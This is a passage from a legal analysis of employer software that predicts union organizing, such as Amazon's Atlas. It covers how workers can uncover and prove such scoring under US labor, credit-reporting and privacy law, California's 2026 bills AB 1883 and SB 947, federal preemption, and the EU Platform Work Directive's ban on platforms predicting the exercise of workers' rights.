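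The Staten Island case shows how much difference this makes. Workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse voted for a union in 2022 and still have no contract. In 2026 the Board ordered Amazon to negotiate with them, and that October it was defending the order in the Fifth Circuit, according to Law360's *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*. The Delta workers got a contract two and a half years after Unifor's second application, though nobody has counted their ballots.

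Even British Columbia's stronger remedies did not directly address Atlas. A remedy aimed at a prediction system would require the employer to disclose the scores, delete any based on protected activity, and show which decisions relied on them. No board appears to have ordered any of this against Amazon.

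## How can workers discover a prediction system and prove how it was used?

A labor board can't order an employer to disclose or delete union scores until someone shows that the scores exist. In the United States, a worker usually has to do this, with six months to file a charge, almost no right to see the employer's files beforehand, and often no reason to suspect that anyone has scored her. Workers who can't count on a leak have some legal ways to get information, but most help people who already have a union or already know what to ask for.

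### When the six months begin

Suppose the company transferred Dana, the likely organizer in the earlier example, in January, and she learns in October that a program had flagged her. A charge about the transfer filed then would look three months late.

In *United Food & Commercial Workers International Union v. National Labor Relations Board* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that the six-month filing deadline starts running only when the person filing "knows or has reason to know" of the unfair labor practice. The Board has used wording more favorable to workers, requiring "clear and unequivocal notice". The company would argue that Dana knew about the transfer on the day it happened. She would reply that a transfer is not a violation in itself, and that she had no sign of the motive until October. The Board does not appear to have decided this question in a case about a secret score.

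Dana could also argue that the company hid the facts. *National Labor Relations Board v. Regency Grand Nursing & Rehabilitation Center* sets out the Board's test, which requires that the employer deliberately concealed material facts and that the worker was ignorant of them through no fault or lack of diligence of her own. Regency Grand had recognized a union about eight months before anyone filed a charge. According to the Third Circuit, the Board accepted the charge because the employees had learned of the recognition less than six months before filing.

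Keeping quiet may not count as concealment, however. In the NLRB's *Brown & Sharpe Mfg. Co.*, the General Counsel dismissed charges of bad-faith bargaining, then revived them two years later when documents surfaced about the company's preparations for the talks. He argued that the company had fraudulently concealed the facts by not disclosing the documents. The Board rejected that argument, although an appeals court then asked it to explain its standard. Under the Board's reasoning, an employer that never mentions its scores might not be concealing them. Dana would have a better case if a manager had told her that the company scored nobody.

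The case also shows that filing too early is risky. The D.C. Circuit (1995) explained that the General Counsel can't revive a dismissed charge after the six months unless the employer fraudulently concealed the relevant facts. If Dana files on a hunch and the regional office dismisses the charge, a document that proves her right a year later may come too late to revive it.

A worker is usually safest filing a timely charge about whatever she can see, such as the transfer, with as much evidence as she has. The Board lets the General Counsel add a late allegation if it is closely related to a timely one, and in *Regency Grand* it accepted an amended charge on that basis. If the score turns up while the charge about the transfer is still open, the General Counsel could probably add an allegation about it.

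Journalists began publishing the Atlas files in June 2026, so Amazon could argue that its employees have had reason to know about Atlas since then, and that their time to challenge earlier uses runs out in December. The employees could answer that even if they knew Atlas existed, they didn't know how it was used at their warehouse. Either way, a new use of a score against them would start a new six-month filing period.

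### Subpoenas

In an ordinary lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses before trial, but the NLRB allows very little of this. *NLRB Rolls Back Contractor's Subpoena For Agency Docs* (Stawicki, 2021) reported that the Board refused to enforce part of an employer's subpoena for the agency's investigative files, citing "well-established" limits on pretrial discovery. The same limits keep workers from searching an employer's files.

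Parties can subpoena documents for a hearing. Under the Board's subpoena rule, which Casemine reproduces, a party applies to the regional director before the hearing or to the judge once it has begun, and need not tell the other side. The director or judge must grant the application. Anyone who doesn't intend to comply has five days to object. If Dana's case reached a hearing, she or the General Counsel could subpoena the vendor's contract, the scores and the emails about them.

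But Dana's case goes to a hearing only if the General Counsel issues a complaint, and that requires evidence. Regional directors can subpoena an uncooperative employer during the investigation, though general counsels have not always wanted them to. The National Law Review's *NLRB General Counsel Seeks to Limit Use of Investigative Subpoenas* describes a memo in which Peter Robb, General Counsel in President Trump's first term, warned that these subpoenas could prolong investigations. When an employer's refusal to cooperate was significant, he preferred that regions issue a complaint on the evidence they already had. That helps a worker who has witnesses, but in a case about a hidden score the region may have no evidence. Carey's February guidance creates the same problem because it tells regions to wait for the worker's own evidence.

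The records must also still exist when someone asks for them, and software may overwrite last month's scores with this month's. The NLRB's *Bench Book* (2020), a manual for the agency's judges, added sections on the duty to preserve evidence and the consequences of destroying it, and the 2024 edition noted that disputes over electronic records were becoming more frequent. A judge may infer that destroyed records would have hurt the party that destroyed them. A worker who suspects the company has scored them should therefore ask it in writing, as early as possible, to keep every version of the scores.

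### What a recognized union can demand

Workers with a union have much stronger rights to information, because Section 8(a)(5) requires the employer to bargain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Law at Work* (1997) reported that the Board ruled that year, in *Colgate-Palmolive*, that employers must bargain over hidden cameras. The Seventh Circuit later explained that the Board had compared the cameras to drug tests, medical examinations and polygraphs, which employers already had to bargain over. Like them, a hidden camera can expose misconduct and cost someone a job. A secret score that managers use to choose whom to transfer seems at least as similar to a polygraph as a hidden camera is.

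The Seventh Circuit's case involved National Steel Corporation, not the shipbuilder that filmed rallies. In February 1999, the company hid a camera in a manager's file cabinet to find out who was using the office at night. According to *Nat'l Steel Corp v. NLRB*, the camera caught a union member making long-distance calls, and the company fired him. While the union was contesting the firing, its local president, Donald Ogle, came across *Colgate-Palmolive* and took a copy to a meeting with the company. He could do this only because the firing had revealed the camera. A union-prediction system may never lead to an event that reveals it to workers.

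Employers often answer requests for information about their monitoring by saying that disclosure would defeat its purpose. Mondaq (2002) describes a Board decision against a company that gave this reason for refusing to tell a union where its hidden cameras were. The Board faulted the company for refusing to bargain and for failing to look for an arrangement that would meet its concern about secrecy. An employer with a secret scoring system would probably have to bargain and look for such an arrangement too, for instance by disclosing the inputs but not the source code.

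A union that wins such a case may still be unable to protect its members' jobs. *The Union Workplace Meets Big Brother* recounts how Anheuser-Busch hid cameras in an area where employees took breaks in June 1998. The company fired, suspended or warned 16 workers for misconduct caught on camera, which for some included smoking marijuana or urinating on company property. In 2005, the D.C. Circuit agreed that the company should have bargained over the cameras and found that the Board had poorly justified denying the 16 any compensation. But the court did not award compensation, and the Act's ban on reinstating people fired for cause is a serious obstacle.

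Employers also argue that a union gives up the right to bargain by signing a contract with a broad management-rights clause. The Board rejected this argument in December 2024 in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, another case about cameras. According to Foley & Lardner's *National Labor Relations Board Makes It Difficult for Unionized Employers* (2024), the decision requires a "clear and unmistakable" waiver and overruled a 2019 decision more favorable to employers. The Board's present majority may well return to the 2019 rule.

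### Confidential scores

An employer must also give a union the relevant information it needs to represent its members. The closest precedent for a dispute over an algorithm is the Supreme Court's decision in *Detroit Edison* (1979). In 1971, Detroit Edison, a power company, invited bids for six jobs maintaining instruments at its plant in Monroe, Michigan. Ten members of the plant's bargaining unit applied, but none passed the company's aptitude tests, and the company hired from outside the unit. The union challenged the decision under its contract and asked for the tests, the answer sheets and each applicant's score.

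The company refused to hand over any of these, but it gave the union its studies of how well the tests predicted performance, a consultant's report, sample questions, scoring details, and the scores without names. It also offered to release the named score of anyone who signed a waiver and to show the tests to a psychologist chosen by the union. The union declined both offers, and the Board ordered the company to turn over everything it had withheld.

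The Supreme Court sided with the company. Applicants who saw the questions in advance could spoil the tests, and the justices doubted that a court could punish the union for leaking the questions. They also thought the company could insist on consent before releasing named scores, because people are sensitive about evidence of their competence and some low scorers had left the company after others harassed them. The Court refused to hold that a union's interest in relevant information must always prevail over other interests.

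The union lost *Detroit Edison*, but the case is still a useful model. A company that scores workers will probably say that the formula belongs to the vendor and that the scores are private. Those objections might justify conditions on disclosure, but a union could still ask for what Detroit Edison gave voluntarily: accuracy studies, an explanation of the scoring, and the scores without names. It could also accept an expert bound to secrecy and collect signed waivers. The waivers matter because courts have taken test-takers' privacy seriously. Hinshaw's *Employer need not Disclose Result of Psychological Aptitude Tests to Union* describes a 2011 case in which applicants for Postal Service jobs kept a legitimate expectation of privacy even though the employer had warned them in writing that it might sometimes disclose their results.

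Detroit Edison's reasons for secrecy would also be weaker for a union score. The company had promised the applicants confidentiality, but an employer that scores workers in secret has made them no such promise. The Board also has no good reason to protect an employer's ability to predict organizing, even though a union score, like the company's test, would become less accurate if workers knew what went into it, since they might stop posting complaints where managers could read them.

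All of this comes too late for a first organizing drive, when an employer has the most use for predictions but doesn't yet have to bargain with a union. A union that represents one warehouse would also have a weaker claim to the prediction scores for warehouses it is still trying to organize.

### Contract clauses on technology

A union with a contract doesn't have to rely on the Board to force disclosure, because the contract itself can require it. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) collected examples for the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, which now keeps a public inventory of such clauses. Marriott hotel workers won 165 days' notice of new technology. Some contracts require the employer to let the union see recordings before disciplining anyone. A contract for engineers employed by the state of Massachusetts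 let them switch off GPS tracking at lunch and on breaks.

Professional athletes have some of the strongest contract clauses. The basketball players' union can hire experts to check that wearable sensors work as the league says, and its 2017 contract barred teams from using the data in negotiating a player's pay. The football players' 2020 contract set up a joint committee on sensors and a complaint procedure. Few warehouse workers have that much bargaining power, but the right to have an expert test the system would be the most useful of these clauses to a union that suspects an employer is scoring its members.

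Ordinary contracts offer less. In Equitable Growth's survey of union members, 23 percent said their contract required notice of new monitoring, and 18 percent said the employer had to explain how it would use the data. Clauses that let workers see or correct the data were among the rarest, and only 12 percent reported a right to correct it. Among members whose union last bargained in 2021 or earlier, 51 percent reported some clause on monitoring, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Unions were apparently adding these clauses more slowly than employers were adopting monitoring software.

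AFSCME's *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), a presentation by a large union of public employees, suggests a contract clause saying that monitoring should not be "implemented, expanded, or modified without prior notice and bargaining with the Union". An employer could argue that a model built on old attendance records and survey answers doesn't monitor anyone. A clause that also named scores and predictions would cover such a model. AFSCME also offers its negotiators a template for requesting information about new technology, which a union can use without waiting for a new contract.

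### Public reports by employers and consultants

Workers without a union can look up their employer in a public register. The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 (LMRDA) requires employers and consultants to report agreements to persuade employees about organizing. They must also report paid surveillance in connection with a labor dispute, the duty Abruzzo mentioned in her memo. Employers file Form LM-10 and consultants file Form LM-20.

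The law's reporting requirement exempts lawyers' work for their clients and consultants who only give the employer "advice". Under the usual reading, a consultant who writes the employer's speeches but never speaks to the workers doesn't have to report. Frerick and colleagues say most consultants operate within this exemption. The same consultants could advise a company on which warehouses might unionize.

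In 2016, the department estimated how many reports it would receive if it narrowed the exemption.

| Report | Under the existing reading | With a narrower exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Employers (LM-10) | 957 | 2,777 |
| Consultants (LM-20) | 387 | 4,194 |

By these estimates, the register was missing more than 90 percent of the consultants' reports that a narrower reading of the exemption would produce. A federal court blocked the narrower rule that year, and the exemption survives. According to Frerick and colleagues, many of those who must report don't, or they report late and with few details. LaborLab, an advocacy group, has complained to the department that consultants in the campaign at UnityPoint, the Iowa hospital, did not adequately report their work.

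Even a complete register would have a large gap, because a company that buys "employee listening" software in a quiet year can say there was no labor dispute, and a company that builds its own model has no consultant to report. The register is better for finding people who might have made a dossier than for finding the score itself, but a consultant's name gives a worker's lawyer someone to subpoena.

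### Scores as consumer reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) could give workers access to the score itself. A "consumer report" includes information from a reporting agency about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, if anyone uses it or expects to use it in deciding whether to employ that person. An employer needs the worker's written permission to obtain such a report, and must give her a copy before it fires or demotes her because of it. The worker can ask the agency for her file, dispute errors in it, and learn which employers obtained a report on her in the past two years. She can also sue without waiting for the General Counsel or another government official to act.

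In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes rules under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, issued a circular applying the act to background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers buy from other companies. The circular noted that employers might use such reports to predict union organizing. It treated a vendor as a reporting agency if the vendor gathers data from sources other than the client and uses it to train a program that assesses workers.

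The Trump administration later withdrew the circular, but the statute did not change, so workers can still ask a court to adopt the bureau's interpretation. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik did so in January 2026 in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc.*, a proposed class action against a company that sells hiring software. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that they accuse Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, of collecting data from sources such as social media and selling employers rankings of candidates. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they also allege that the software labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before a human reads their applications.

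Kistler moved to federal court in March, and in April Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports Eightfold's argument that it only makes software that employers use to analyze, for their own use, information applicants have provided. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The case does not involve unions, but vendors of union predictions could make the same defense. The defense is good if the software uses only the client's own data, but poor if the vendor adds information it has collected elsewhere.

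The dossiers on hospital workers fit the statute best, because IRI Consultants was an outside firm paid to compile them, they described named individuals, and they apparently drew on more than conversations with the workers. Atlas fits badly, because Amazon runs it for itself and it scores buildings. The consent requirement is another weakness, since an employer can put a permission form in the hiring paperwork, and a worker who needs the job will sign it. The employer would still have to give her a copy of the report before acting on it.

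### Access requests in California

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, workers can ask a covered employer and find out what it collects about them and why, including whether it buys data on them or follows their social media. They can obtain the data and ask the employer to correct or delete it. They can also authorize someone else, such as a union the employer doesn't recognize, to make the request, so they can use this right during a first organizing drive. Twenty-four states have general privacy laws, but only California's covers employees, according to Frerick and colleagues.

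The act's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone. A score for Dana's likelihood of organizing should qualify even if she never told the company anything about unions. The employer normally has 45 days to answer a request and may take another 45, so a worker who asks promptly should have a reply before the six-month deadline for filing a charge with the NLRB.

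A site-level score is harder to obtain this way because it describes a building, not a person. A worker at Amazon's Riverside warehouse could ask for her answers to the daily questions and any comments Amazon had linked to her name. If hundreds of her colleagues did the same, they might work out which of their data was available to Atlas, but not how the model used it.

Workers also can't sue their employer for ignoring a request, so they have to complain to the state and hope that it acts. An employer may deny having a score and be believed. But a false written denial would help workers prove to the NLRB that the concealment was deliberate.

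### The records that would settle a case

Workers who get as far as a subpoena should request the score along with records showing its date and who read it, because the score proves little without them.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The contract or design document | What the company wanted to predict, whatever the dashboard calls it |
| The list of inputs | Whether the program counted protected activity, such as a petition or a group complaint |
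| Every past score, with dates | Whether the score came before the decision, and whether it jumped after a worker spoke up |
| The log of who opened it | Whether the manager who made the decision had seen the score |
| Later transfers, discipline, schedules and cameras | What changed for flagged workers, and whether it also changed for others |

The log is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Without it, the company can admit that it scored Dana but say that the manager who moved her didn't know about the score.

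Records of later decisions allow a comparison that no single worker could make. For example, if a company scored 1,000 employees and flagged 50, its records could show how many it transferred in the six months before and after the scoring.

| | Transferred before | Transferred after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flagged workers | 2 (4%) | 10 (20%) |
| 950 unflagged workers | 38 (4%) | 57 (6%) |

Transfers rose a little among the unflagged workers, perhaps because the company was busy. If flagged workers had followed the same trend, about three of them would have moved, not ten. If each of the 50 flagged workers had a 6 percent chance of being transferred, ten or more transfers would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. About seven of the ten transfers therefore appear to be connected to the flag.

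They can't show that Dana's was one of the seven, but under *Wright Line*, hostility to organizing need only have been a motivating factor. The comparison would support the inference that it was, especially alongside a log showing that her manager opened the file the day before.

The company's best reply would be that the program flagged people for something that leads to transfers anyway. If it gives high scores to workers with poor attendance, and managers move people with poor attendance to other shifts, flagged workers will move more often even if no manager has ever seen a score. A fairer test would compare workers just above and below the cutoff. If the program flags everyone above 70, workers who scored 69 and 71 should be nearly alike, so a sharp difference in how managers treated them would suggest that the flag was the cause. Only a large employer would have enough workers near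 the cutoff for this test.

The same method could work for site-level scores. Amazon tracks its warehouses from month to month, so its records could show whether new managers, consultants or cameras tended to arrive soon after a site's rating fell. But Amazon might also have sent them because a local manager heard about a union and called head office. To tell which prompted the response, the General Counsel would need the date when someone at the company first reported organizing at each site.

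## Which US privacy and AI statutes restrict prediction of union activity?

No US privacy or AI statute clearly forbids employers from predicting whether their workers will organize. California came closest in 2026, when its legislature considered two bills that would have restricted such predictions, but it removed or weakened the relevant clauses before passing the bills. Federal eavesdropping law restricts only some of the ways an employer might collect the data.

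### Wiretaps and stored messages

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to email and other electronic messages in 1986. The Act prohibits using a device to intercept the contents of a phone call, a message or a private conversation. Under federal law, an employer can usually comply by getting one participant's consent. Many employers have staff sign a policy that allows the company to monitor its phones and email, and courts often accept this as consent if the policy is broad enough. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a saleswoman who had accepted monitoring of her sales calls had not agreed to let a supervisor listen to a personal one. A worker who phones an organizer from her desk could make the same argument if the policy mentioned only business calls.

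Most courts apply the Wiretap Act only to messages captured in transit. Software that reads stored email falls under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which prohibits unauthorized access to stored messages. But that Act exempts the service provider, which is usually the employer on a company email system. In 2003, the Third Circuit applied this exemption to Nationwide, an insurance company that had searched an agent's email on its own server.

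Workers have better protection for accounts their employer doesn't run. Robert Konop, a pilot at Hawaiian Airlines, had a password-protected website where he criticized the company and urged colleagues to consider a different union. A vice-president logged in under the names of two other pilots, with their permission. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit held that the vice-president had not intercepted anything, because the pages were already in storage. But it let Konop's claim under the Stored Communications Act go ahead, because only a user of the site could let someone else in and the court had to assume that neither pilot had ever used it.

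A manager who pressures a member of a closed Facebook group for her password takes a legal risk. In 2009 a New Jersey jury found against a restaurant company whose managers had gained access to an employees' private group that way. The manager is much safer if a member shows him the posts unprompted. The law is less clear if he joins under a false name, because the group's administrator did let him in.

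These laws do little to restrict union scores. Federal appeals courts have held since the 1980s that the Wiretap Act does not cover video without sound, so it does not stop an employer from filming who sits with whom in a break room. Adding a microphone could make the same camera illegal. Sick days, turnover and the distance to a union office are not communications, and when a worker answers a survey question, the employer is a party to the message. Once an employer lawfully has a message, neither Act limits what the employer may infer from it.

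### A ban that California removed

California's AB 1883, which Assemblymember Isaac Bryan introduced in February 2026, would have addressed inference directly. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) collects the versions of the bill's text and the legislature's analyses. The first draft barred any workplace surveillance tool that "identifies, profiles, or infers information about" workers engaging in legally protected activity. The version the Assembly passed in May, by 52 votes to 12, kept only the ban on inferring, the part most relevant to predicting union activity.

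Even under this version, an employer could have argued that the protection did not cover a forecast about someone who had not yet done anything, because it applied to workers "engaging in" protected activity.

The question stopped mattering in practice in early July, when the Senate's labor committee deleted the clause. The committee also deleted limits on facial recognition and on inferring characteristics such as religion or disability. In August the Senate removed workers' right to sue and the bill's coverage of independent contractors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on September 30, as chapter 853.

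The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data, which means measurements of nervous system activity. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can seek up to $500 for each violation.

A Senate analysis from August 24, more than seven weeks after the deletion, still quoted Bryan claiming that the bill would stop employers from inferring "the likelihood of unionizing". The enacted text does not prohibit this, so lawyers and journalists who rely on that analysis will get the law wrong.

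The rule on emotions could still unintentionally affect some union-prediction systems. Some employers use software that gauges the sentiment of employees' messages, and a program that labels a named worker "angry" arguably infers her emotional state. The first draft defined emotion recognition by physical signs such as facial expressions and heart rate. The final version has no such definition, which supports applying it to written messages. But the examples lawmakers discussed were tools that monitor call-center workers' tone of voice, which suggests a narrower reading. A site-level tool that counts complaints about restrooms would probably be lawful under either reading, since it does not infer any individual's feelings.

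### From "or" to "and"

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, carried a similar bill, SB 7, through the legislature in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, he complained of "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even harmless tools, and of an overly broad limit on using customer ratings to judge workers. He also wanted to see how well new state privacy regulations worked first. Those regulations take effect in January 2027 and will require businesses to give notice of automated decisions about matters such as employment, and in many cases to let people opt out or appeal to a human.

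McNerney's new bill dropped the advance notice requirement that Newsom had objected to. It began with two restrictions on predictions, and legislators narrowed both over the summer.

| Version | Predictions and legal rights | Other predictions about workers |
|---|---|---|
| February | Employer may not use a system to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action" over a worker's exercise of legal rights | Banned |
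| May 14 | "Predict or take adverse action" | Banned if the employer intends to use them for an employment decision |
| July 2 | "Predict and take adverse action" | Same as in May |
| August 21 and final | "Predict and take adverse action" | No restriction |

In May, the first restriction used "or", which would have made it illegal to use software to predict who would exercise their legal rights, regardless of what the employer did next. The Assembly's judiciary committee changed "or" to "and". Its analyst called this a clarifying amendment and explained that the bill prohibits using a system to predict "and then take adverse action based on that prediction".

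Newsom signed the bill, now chapter 859, on the same day as AB 1883. It applies from July 1, 2027. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a summary published shortly before he signed by CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers, also describes the ban as one on predicting and taking adverse action. The chaptered text confirms that reading.

The clause therefore does not cover prediction alone. An employer can score every worker in California on how likely they are to join a union, keep the scores and discuss them at head office without violating it. A lawyer could argue that "and" joins two separate bans, but the committee replaced "or" with "and" to rule out that reading.

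The clause is also hard to apply when the employer does act, because it prohibits adverse action against a worker "for exercising" her legal rights, and the typical target of a prediction has not exercised them yet. If an employer transferred Dana, the likely organizer in the earlier example, before she signed a union card, it could argue that it had nothing to retaliate against. In *Parexel*, the Board rejected a similar argument under federal law, and the judiciary committee's analysis helps her, since it describes the target as employees "likely to exercise legal rights". The employer might also argue that a manager, not the software, made the transfer, but this argument is weaker because the statute defines automated systems to include those that assist human decisions.

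A site-level score is even harder to challenge. If a company sends anti-union consultants to a site because its score predicts organizing, it has not obviously taken adverse action against any particular worker.

### What remains in SB 947

Most of SB 947 concerns discipline and firing. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for either decision. If it relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that it used the system. The worker can then request a description of the data about them that the system used.

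These rules could help a fired organizer find out that software was involved, which matters because she has only six months to file a federal charge. The July version would have helped her much more, because an employer answering a worker's request would have had to disclose the system's name, vendor and output, including her score. The August amendments removed that duty. Dana probably wouldn't receive even the shorter notice, because the employer could call her transfer a staffing decision rather than discipline.

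The law also makes discipline cases easier to prove than prediction cases. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system. This shift in the burden of proof applies only to the rules on discipline and firing. Under the clause on predictions, the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor would have to prove both the prediction and its link to what the employer did.

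Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, far less than anti-union consultants can charge per day, although courts may also award punitive damages. The statute itself doesn't let workers sue, because the Assembly deleted that right in June. They might try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf. But the judiciary committee's analyst assumed that only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors could bring cases, and expected them to pursue only the worst violations.

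### The arguments over the ban

Lawmakers knew that union prediction was one of the uses at issue. A June committee analysis cited the survey company Perceptyx and its "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups or locations where workers might organize.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills. It argued that SB 947 would protect workers from being "profiled and disciplined based on actions they have not committed". The argument applies well to union scores, since many of their flags may be wrong. It also supports banning the use of such predictions in any employment decision, a ban that legislators removed in August.

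The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a large coalition of business groups, argued that SB 947 would raise costs, expose small employers to lawsuits over minor mistakes and discourage tools that could reduce human bias. It also objected that requiring corroboration of every output would make performance tracking useless where supervisors can't watch everyone. These objections mostly concern the rules on discipline, and none is a reason employers would need to predict who will exercise a legal right.

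A better objection to the broader ban on predictions was that a hospital might have broken the law by using software to forecast which nurses would be absent on a holiday and adjusting the schedule. The bill defined the banned analysis as any system that predicts a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions", and the employment decisions it covered included work schedules. That is a reason to remove the broader ban, but not to change "or" to "and" in the clause about legal rights. Legislators could have let hospitals forecast absences and still prohibited forecasts of who would join a union.

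### Other states and Congress

The notice laws in Connecticut, Delaware and New York usually require only a general statement that the employer monitors email or internet use, so an employer can comply without disclosing that it analyzes the data for signs of organizing. Connecticut also has a stronger rule, which bars employers from electronically monitoring employees in areas meant for their comfort, such as lounges and locker rooms. That rule would prohibit a break-room camera that federal labor law often permits if it was installed before the union drive.

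Other state laws restrict some of the data an employer could use to predict union activity. About half the states forbid employers from demanding workers' social-media passwords. California and some other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue for violations. An employer that follows all these rules can still use attendance records and surveys to predict union activity.

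Newer state AI laws mostly target discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline. It also prohibits uses that discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics, which do not include union support. Such a law would restrict a score that predicts union activity only if the score also disadvantaged a protected group, such as older workers or one ethnic group.

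The California Consumer Privacy Act gives workers access to their data and lets them limit how a business uses sensitive information, which includes union membership. This could restrict an employer that feeds membership records into a model, but it may not cover a forecast that someone might join a union, because the forecast does not obviously reveal that she is a member.

Senator Bob Casey of Pennsylvania introduced two bills in 2023, neither of which Congress has enacted. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would require employers to disclose their surveillance of workers and would restrict some kinds of data collection, including collection that interferes with organizing. The No Robot Bosses Act, which is closer to SB 947, would bar employers from relying exclusively on automated systems for employment decisions and would require bias testing and human oversight. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would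 do more to limit union prediction, but its effect would depend partly on whether courts considered a secret score to be interference.

### Preemption

A state that wanted to go further than California would face preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The NLRA has no preemption clause, so the Supreme Court set the limits in two main cases.

The first, *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), began when unions picketed a lumber business to pressure it into an agreement that would require its employees to join. A California court awarded the business damages. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that states may not regulate conduct that the NLRA arguably protects or prohibits. This rule applied even though the NLRB had declined to take the dispute. The General Counsel's withdrawal of the 2022 memo on automated monitoring therefore doesn't give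 states authority to regulate the subject.

The second case, *Machinists* (1976), concerned conduct that the Act neither protects nor prohibits. Union members in Wisconsin refused to work overtime during contract negotiations, and a state commission ordered them to stop. The Court ruled against the state because Congress had meant to leave such tactics to "the free play of economic forces".

Together, these rules would make a state ban on predicting union activity vulnerable to a preemption challenge. If Section 8(a)(1) arguably prohibits such prediction, an employer could argue that *Garmon* preempts the ban. If the Act permits it, the employer could argue under *Machinists* that Congress left employers free to do it. The state could answer that Congress decided nothing about forecasting software in 1935 or 1947, but the Board has regulated spying on unions from its start, and a court might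 well treat prediction as a new form of spying.

On a similar question, a trial judge blocked California's law on anti-union meetings, finding that the NLRA probably preempted it.

A general privacy rule is much easier to defend against a preemption challenge. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts requirement that health plans cover mental illness, partly because it treated union and non-union workers alike. The Court has also asked whether the dispute before the state court is the same one the Board could have decided. A state court can decide whether an employer recorded a private conversation without consent without considering whether the speakers mentioned a union. But a claim that an employer scored workers on their union sympathies would raise nearly the same question as a federal charge.

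SB 947 is only partly exposed to NLRA preemption. Its clause on predictions covers all legal rights, so the state could use it to protect workers who were likely to claim unpaid wages without touching the NLRA. An employer accused of transferring a union supporter would have a stronger preemption defense. Another clause, which bans using an automated system to violate any labor law, including federal law, is also vulnerable to preemption. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from repeat violators of the NLRA because a state may not add its own punishment to the federal remedies. If a court struck down or limited either clause, the rest of SB 947 would survive because the statute is severable.

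States have the most freedom to protect workers whom the NLRA excludes. SB 947 applies to state and local government employers, so California can enforce its clause on predictions for a city's staff without facing an NLRA preemption defense. The bill also covered independent contractors, including app-based drivers, until amendments in August removed them. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had opposed the bill. SB 947 will not protect Amazon Flex drivers, whose Facebook groups Amazon monitored, if they really are contractors.

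## How do European and British laws treat the same conduct?

The European Union bans digital platforms from predicting whether their workers will organize. Under Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, a company such as Uber or Deliveroo may not "process personal data to predict the exercise of fundamental rights", including freedom of association and the right to collective bargaining and action. The prediction itself breaks the rule, so, unlike under California's SB 947, a courier would not have to show that the company acted on it. But the ban does not protect warehouse workers, and most EU governments missed the December 2, 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law.

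### What the platform ban covers

Article 7 has no exception for consent or business need. It also forbids platforms from inferring trade union membership, processing data about private conversations (including those with workers' representatives), or collecting data about people while they are not working or offering to work. The bans apply from the start of recruitment. A program that scanned a closed Facebook group of drivers for talk of a strike would probably break several of them. Article 7 covers only automated systems, so it would not apply to a manager who read the group himself.

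The ban also covers some site-level scores. It applies based on whether the platform uses personal data and what it is trying to predict, and the result doesn't have to name anyone. A delivery app that pooled its couriers' messages to forecast which city would strike next would be processing personal data for a forbidden purpose. If the app used only the local minimum wage and the distance to a union office, the ban probably wouldn't apply.

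Unlike the NLRA, the directive protects self-employed people as well as employees from these practices. Platforms that use subcontractors must give the subcontractors' workers the same protection. But the directive covers only services that customers request, that operate at least partly online, that organize individuals' paid work as an essential component, and that use automated monitoring or decision-making. It excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets, such as renting out homes. Drivers who get their shifts through an app like Amazon Flex would have a good claim to be covered, but nurses and supermarket cashiers would not, even if software monitors them closely.

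Platforms must also tell workers in writing which automated systems they use, what data these systems collect and how the data affect decisions. Workers' representatives get a detailed version before a system goes into use, along with the platform's assessment of the risks to personal data. A platform could still hide a forbidden system, but only by omitting it from documents that regulators can demand. Under the directive, national data-protection authorities enforce these rules and can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

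### The missed deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the directive, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian summary of reporting by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented it in part. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted the same countries except Lithuania, and found that eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in the EUobserver report *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, added that unions feared some governments would use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

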